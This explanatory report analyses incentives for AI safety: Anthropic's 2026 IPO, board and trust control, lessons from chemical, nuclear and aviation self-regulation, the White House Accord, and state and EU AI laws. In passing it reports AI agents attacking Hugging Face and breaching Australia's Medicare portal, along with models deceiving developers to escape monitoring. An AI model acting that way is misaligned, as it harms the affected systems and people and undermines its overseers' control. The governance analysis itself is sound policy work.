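Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, let investors put a price on a company that advertises its caution. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it priced 980 million shares at $83, and raised $81.3 billion. Ali (2026), in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*, and finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) give the prices that followed:

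| Date | Opening price | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first day of trading | $111.50 | $97.17 |
| 24 November | Not given | $81.91 |
| 25 November | Not given | $82.79 |

Investors paid more than Anthropic had expected to charge, despite many warnings about the dangers of AI. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. On the day Anthropic set the price, a coalition of critics accused it of racing to build self-improving AI first, in a statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

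A company can therefore be frank about terrible risks and still raise record sums, but investors may have paid for its growth and only tolerated its caution. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in October, then lowered their estimates to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaleej Times. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic has a legal duty to a public purpose. This is hard to test because there is no otherwise identical company without that duty.

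It is also unclear how much caution the buyers expected. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace the development of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Investors had more reason to allow for a long and expensive delay if they believed Amodei's promise than if they relied on the prospectus.

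We can learn little from a single price move, such as the fall in Anthropic's shares on 24 November. They fell 6.5% that day, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the same exchange, fell 1.4% and Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, fell 5.9%. Anthropic did about 5 percentage points worse than the index but less than 1 point worse than Nvidia. Its shares had also traded for only four days, too few to show how much they normally move.

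Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause of the fall, which reached 13% at its worst point during the day, was not immediately clear. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* discussed overpriced shares and a possible slowdown in building data centres.

There is very little evidence on how investors respond to AI accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, so researchers had no daily share price to measure. Google was publicly traded, but it earns so much from other businesses that an accident during a test would hardly affect its value. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had postponed a training run is a more promising case, but researchers would need several such announcements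 to separate the effect of pauses from ordinary price fluctuations.

Some of Anthropic's investors also profit when it moves quickly. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering. They gain as shareholders if Anthropic avoids a disaster, but they also sell it computing power, and it might order less during a long slowdown.

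### Harm too large to insure

Insurance could reward caution even if customers and investors didn't. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. A safer company then saves money even in years without an accident.

Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is partly because insurers have no history of such accidents to set prices from. They could still cover smaller accidents, so insurance may improve a company's everyday security without doing much about its largest risks.

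Shareholders have too little incentive to demand caution, because they can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and causes a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. Even if the courts took everything it owned, its shareholders would bear only 15% of the harm. Their share would fall to 7.5% if the disaster cost $20 trillion.

Funds that own shares in almost every large company are a partial exception, since a catastrophe would also destroy much of the value of their other holdings. They might want Anthropic to be more careful than its own profits justify. Funds that track the Russell 1000, a list of large American companies, will have reason to buy Anthropic's shares when it joins the list on 11 December. But they buy whatever is on the list, so they would buy shares in a careless company too. They also can't put much pressure on Anthropic through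 their votes, because of how the company is structured.

### Who could stop a dangerous release

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and consider everyone the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

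Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose. They normally need to own at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion. Listing the company therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over its public purpose.

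Winning a lawsuit against the directors would be harder. Directors meet their duty to balance interests if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't decide something that no sensible person would approve. A shareholder who wants faster growth can also invoke the duty, since profit is one of those interests. The law does more to protect directors who choose to delay a product than to force other directors to delay one.

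Control of Anthropic's board matters more in practice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. A majority of the board could presumably replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the co-founders.

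Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, though he expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So the Trust could stop a dangerous release if the founders or enough employees agreed with it. Employees may care a great deal about safety, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests, but many now own shares. Staff and directors other than the founders could sell about 316 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price, from the first day of trading.

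Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A trustee who isn't an AI expert could still ask for an independent assessment and vote to wait for it.

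The Trust has not publicly blocked a release that Anthropic's managers wanted. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the company's own decisions, so the delay doesn't show how the Trust would act if it disagreed with the managers.

OpenAI's safeguard looks stronger on paper. A restructuring completed in October 2025 left the company's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to a statement Delaware's attorney general issued at the time, only the Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

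This committee could block a single model without dismissing anyone, which should make its power easier to use. But when the restructuring took effect, all eight of the Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business. The committee has not publicly overruled OpenAI's managers on a release, and OpenAI presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as its own choice.

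OpenAI's nonprofit board did once use its strongest power, dismissing chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

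The board was not trying to stop a particular model, and employees might be less angry about a delayed product than about losing their chief executive. Even so, directors with full legal control can lose it in practice if the staff and the main investor are prepared to leave.

Meta has no comparable trust or foundation. Zuckerberg holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so the person most able to stop a dangerous release also runs the company. He still chose to delay a Muse model. As far as outsiders can tell, managers made all the known decisions to hold back a frontier model in 2026, and no owner forced them to.

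## What outside enforcement adds, from older industries to AI law

Other dangerous industries have promised to regulate themselves, and researchers have measured some of the results. The chemical industry is the best-studied case. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

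### A pledge without penalties

Responsible Care resembled the safety frameworks of AI companies. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for ongoing reductions in waste, and a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and the association hadn't expelled anyone for doing badly. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of enforcement was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish each other.

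In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the emissions that American factories have had to report since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type, and tracked how the difference changed up to 1996.

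Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have advertised a large, real improvement that the pledge had not caused.

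Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If a company joins because it finds pollution hard to reduce, its slow progress may not be the programme's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. Across 2,735 plants, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In some versions of their analysis, but not others, membership increased toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%.

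Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

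These results weaken the case that audits will fix voluntary AI pledges, though they don't show why certification failed. One likely reason is that the codes covered procedures, so a certifier could confirm that a plant had a pollution programme without checking whether it polluted less. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a company has a risk committee and a testing policy, when the public needs to know whether its models are under control.

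### What public disclosure did

The emissions data in these studies come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created after the Bhopal disaster. Factories have to publish how much of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory doesn't limit the amount. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that publishing the data is meant to lead neighbours, customers and activists to put pressure on polluters, at little expense to the government.

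Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the inventory. But nobody had tracked toxic emissions before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and found that much of their improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries that spent more on controlling other air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, also released fewer toxic chemicals. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state governments the information they needed to regulate.

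There is some evidence that investors reacted. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the data came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Bui objected that earlier share-price studies had treated each company's fall as a separate event, although all the data came out on the same day. Once she corrected for this, oil companies' shares showed no significant reaction. Her correction covers only the oil industry, so investors may still have punished polluters in others.

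Customers had little reason to react to the inventory. Bui contrasts it with food labels, which tell buyers about something they will eat. Petrol from a dirty refinery works as well as petrol from a clean one. AI customers likewise have little reason to react when a company publishes a risk that falls on other people.

How governments handled the data also mattered. *Information Disclosure Policy* found that states that simply passed the figures on reduced the number of pounds released but did little for people's health, while states that processed the figures first did reduce health risks. Companies that want a better total can presumably cut whatever is heaviest, even if it is fairly harmless. A government that receives hundreds of pages of system cards will likewise need staff who can work out which results are alarming.

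The inventory can also miss releases, because a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical than the reporting threshold can stop reporting it. Its recorded releases then drop to zero even if it still releases some. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, examined how such thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from the data.

A more encouraging precedent comes from US states that required factories to write their own plans for preventing pollution. A research summary published by the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering just over 31,000 plants, reports that plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. The laws closely resemble those that now require AI companies to write safety frameworks, and the finding suggests that a compulsory plan can improve conduct even if the company decides what goes in it. But regulators could look up each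 factory's emissions afterwards, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI company is.

### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of experts, including engineers from other companies, to assess each plant, and keeps the results confidential. Joseph Rees studied it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the companies. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

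The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that could shut down a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked having its plant shut down. But this is one industry without a comparison group, and the commission also regulated plants directly, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

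The problem in aviation was instead that pilots had good reason to hide their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and publishes warnings about the hazards it finds. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

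NASA has received more than two million reports. That shows that people trust the system, though not how many crashes it has prevented.

| | Who could punish? | Who checked? | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association, which didn't | The companies themselves | Strong |
| Nuclear power | A regulator that could shut plants | Experts from the institute and other plants | Weak |
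| Aviation reporting | A regulator that waives some penalties | NASA, using the reports | Doesn't affect individual reporters much |
| Frontier AI in the United States | State attorneys general and the FTC | Mostly evaluators the companies choose | Fierce |

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later set out three conditions for success: an outside threat such as government regulation or pressure from campaigners, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The Frontier Model Forum meets the last condition, and METR's work at Anthropic goes some way towards impartial evaluation. The outside threat is the weakest of the three, because no American regulator licenses frontier models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

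Frontier AI shares one advantage with nuclear power, which is that only a few companies are involved and each could suffer for another's accident. But most electricity companies in Rees's time had no rivals in their own areas, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran a reactor. An AI company that shows a competitor its training methods may lose its lead.

Aviation's confidential reporting system is harder to copy in frontier AI because there are so few companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if it received an anonymous report that 700 AI agents had attacked another business, people would soon guess which company's agents they were. Confidential reporting might work better for individual engineers who want to describe a near miss, especially if the reports go to an agency that cannot punish their employer.

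### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four points. Each company should:

1. have robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking other systems;
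2. give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work and to fix problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also say they will meet regularly to set standards. They accept that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

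The text is only 308 words long. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the signatories don't define "robust", name any auditors, set a deadline or say what happens to a company that does nothing. None of the four points requires a company to publish anything, and the auditor's report goes to the board. In the 2023 commitments, companies had at least promised public reports on their models.

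In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of binding agreements for the US government committee that reviews foreign investments examines the pact's wording. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove a breach of them. The author found the word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. But the companies also write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", a firmer statement that a court might give some weight.

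Other critics object to the whole approach. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the pact "no substitute for hard law", according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies can pressure evaluators they hire. The White House did not directly answer the Associated Press's questions about how it would monitor the companies.

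Sanger (2026) noted that the Accord closely follows the 2023 commitments. He quoted Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, as saying the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges wouldn't be enough and so followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger also compared AI companies with drug makers, which can't approve their own drugs, and with Boeing, which can't certify its own planes. He credited the Accord with one advance, that companies will embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. But the Accord's third point mentions only an auditor or evaluator, and a company could meet it with one short visit a year.

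David Sacks, one of the Accord's strongest supporters, praised the companies for accepting responsibility and said this was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more detailed case for the Accord. AI changes quickly, so a law that prescribes particular tests may soon be out of date. Under the Accord, companies can change their controls as they learn and hire the auditor with the best expertise without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may also find a weakness before it hurts anyone. If an accident happens anyway, a court can use the audit to tell whether the company was reckless or unlucky.

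The argument about courts is probably the best of these. If an auditor warns a board committee that a company can't reliably stop its agents and the committee does nothing, the directors will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. The fourth point therefore creates a record that could hurt a careless company in court. But this works only if victims can obtain the auditor's report and a law makes the company liable for the harm. A federal group called the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It is due to report around the start of February 2027, judging by the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

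A company that is free to choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Cato also faulted the Accord because a new company that never signed it would have no duties under it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them. The Accord's vagueness can hurt signatories too, because they don't know whether a good audit will protect them from a lawsuit, or whether the government might punish them by other means, such as export controls. It also gives officials a lot of room to favour some companies and punish others, and Cato cited the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

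### Suing a company over a broken promise

Cato's case relies partly on the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

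Outside enforcement can make a voluntary promise binding, but usually in two stages. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order not to mislead users again. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A company that breaks a safety promise for the first time can therefore expect years of supervision, and large penalties mostly if it does it again.

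The Accord's promises would be difficult to enforce. If a company never hired an outside auditor, the FTC could point to a clear gap between words and conduct, but it would struggle more to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". It would also have to show that consumers cared about the promises. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the Accord, though a bank that chose a supplier for its safety record could say it was misled.

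This kind of enforcement gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less, because they then have less to answer for. Suppose a company can promise either to test every new model for 30 days before release or to test it "appropriately". The specific promise brings it $10 million in goodwill, and the vague one brings $7 million. Even a sincere company has a 5% chance of breaking the specific promise by mistake, while nobody can prove a breach of the vague one. If a proven breach costs $100 million, the specific promise carries an expected loss of $5 million. Its net value is then $5 million, which is less than $7 million, so the company makes the vague promise.

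In general, let B be the goodwill from a specific promise, V the goodwill from a vague one, p the chance of a proven breach and F what that breach costs. The company makes the specific promise only if

pF < B − V.

Here the penalty, F, has to stay below $60 million. A larger penalty would deter some broken promises, but it would also lead careful companies to say less. The FTC's power to punish deception works best alongside a law that specifies what companies must disclose, because then they can't avoid penalties by keeping quiet.

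### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mostly require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same companies | Models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train |
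| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Test models; assess and reduce large-scale risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
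| Who checks | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general sues | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general sues | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3% would be about $1 billion on its revenue for the first nine months of the year. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the European market, which neither state law allows. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version is much closer to California's.

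California's law has the same weakness as enforcement through the FTC. A large developer has to publish a framework and can be fined for not following it, but it writes the framework itself. A cautious lawyer will advise the developer to promise as little as the law allows. The developer can put any further promises in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The law reduces this problem by listing subjects that every framework has to cover, such as how the company sets its thresholds, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use, but a company can still write something bland about each one.

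The EU reduces the problem further with a code of practice that specifies more of the content. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it will have to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

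Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues had already described bills in Illinois and New York that would have required annual third-party audits, but New York dropped the requirement. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the auditor's instructions will matter a great deal, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will give a good report to a company that follows a weak one.

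### Who and what the laws miss

All these laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, and companies can get around that. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a developer can keep a model's training below the threshold and make the model more capable later, for example by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it. The law would then treat a very capable model as a minor one, much as the Toxics Release Inventory omits a factory just below its reporting threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to update or replace thresholds as the technology changes.

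The incidents of 2026 expose another gap. California counts an incident as critical mainly if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk comes about. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the deception rule. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not, because it injured nobody and the company found no sign that the model had read patients' records.

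Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. None of the reporting duties in the table includes warning the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes require this, but usually only if personal data is involved. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify anyone whose systems their models have entered would be easy to follow and would have directly addressed OpenAI's 29-day delay.

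The EU's AI Act may reach further, since research cited by Ansari finds that it applies, with narrow exceptions, to models a company uses only internally. Nobody has worked out in much detail how regulators would enforce this, so it remains unclear whether the internal model that attacked Hugging Face fell under the EU's reporting rules. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see them.

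### Trade secrets

California's and New York's AI laws let companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. In California, a company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could then ask for that version in an investigation. In the EU, the AI Office sees the confidential details and must protect them, while the public gets at most a summary.

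The European method gives regulators much more information, but the public has to trust them to read it carefully and act on it. California lets the public read more, but no outsider routinely compares the published version with the original. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's redactions is in some ways better than either, because it allows someone who has seen the redacted text to say that the public should see it too. Lawmakers could give auditors the same right.

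Under the Toxics Release Inventory, a factory can withhold the name of a chemical if it is a trade secret, but must describe the chemical in general terms and report how much it released. An AI law could likewise let a company keep its training methods secret while requiring it to report how often the model escaped its controls. This won't work for every kind of danger, because some results would reveal the method or help an attacker.

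### Have the laws changed anything?

There is little evidence so far that AI companies behave differently because of these laws. They have produced more documents, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had voluntary frameworks, and it would take a careful comparison to show whether the documents required by law led them to test or protect anything they would otherwise have neglected. Before California's law took effect, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. If xAI and similar companies now publish a report with every model, the law is probably part of the reason.

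California's law was in force during the accidents of 2026 and didn't prevent them, but that isn't a fair test of a disclosure law, just as a factory accident wouldn't prove the Toxics Release Inventory useless. European regulators gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, too recently to judge its effect. Federal policy may also limit state regulation of AI. Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking it in December 2025, and companies may spend less on complying with a law they expect to disappear.

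Measuring the effect of outside enforcement will be harder in AI than it was in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with more than a thousand companies that never joined. Nearly every frontier AI company does business in California and Europe, so there are almost no companies outside those laws to compare them with. Researchers will have to compare the same companies before and after a duty begins, and they will need records from before it began. Bui did not have such records for toxic emissions. The audits in Illinois don't start until 2028, so there is still time to collect these records.
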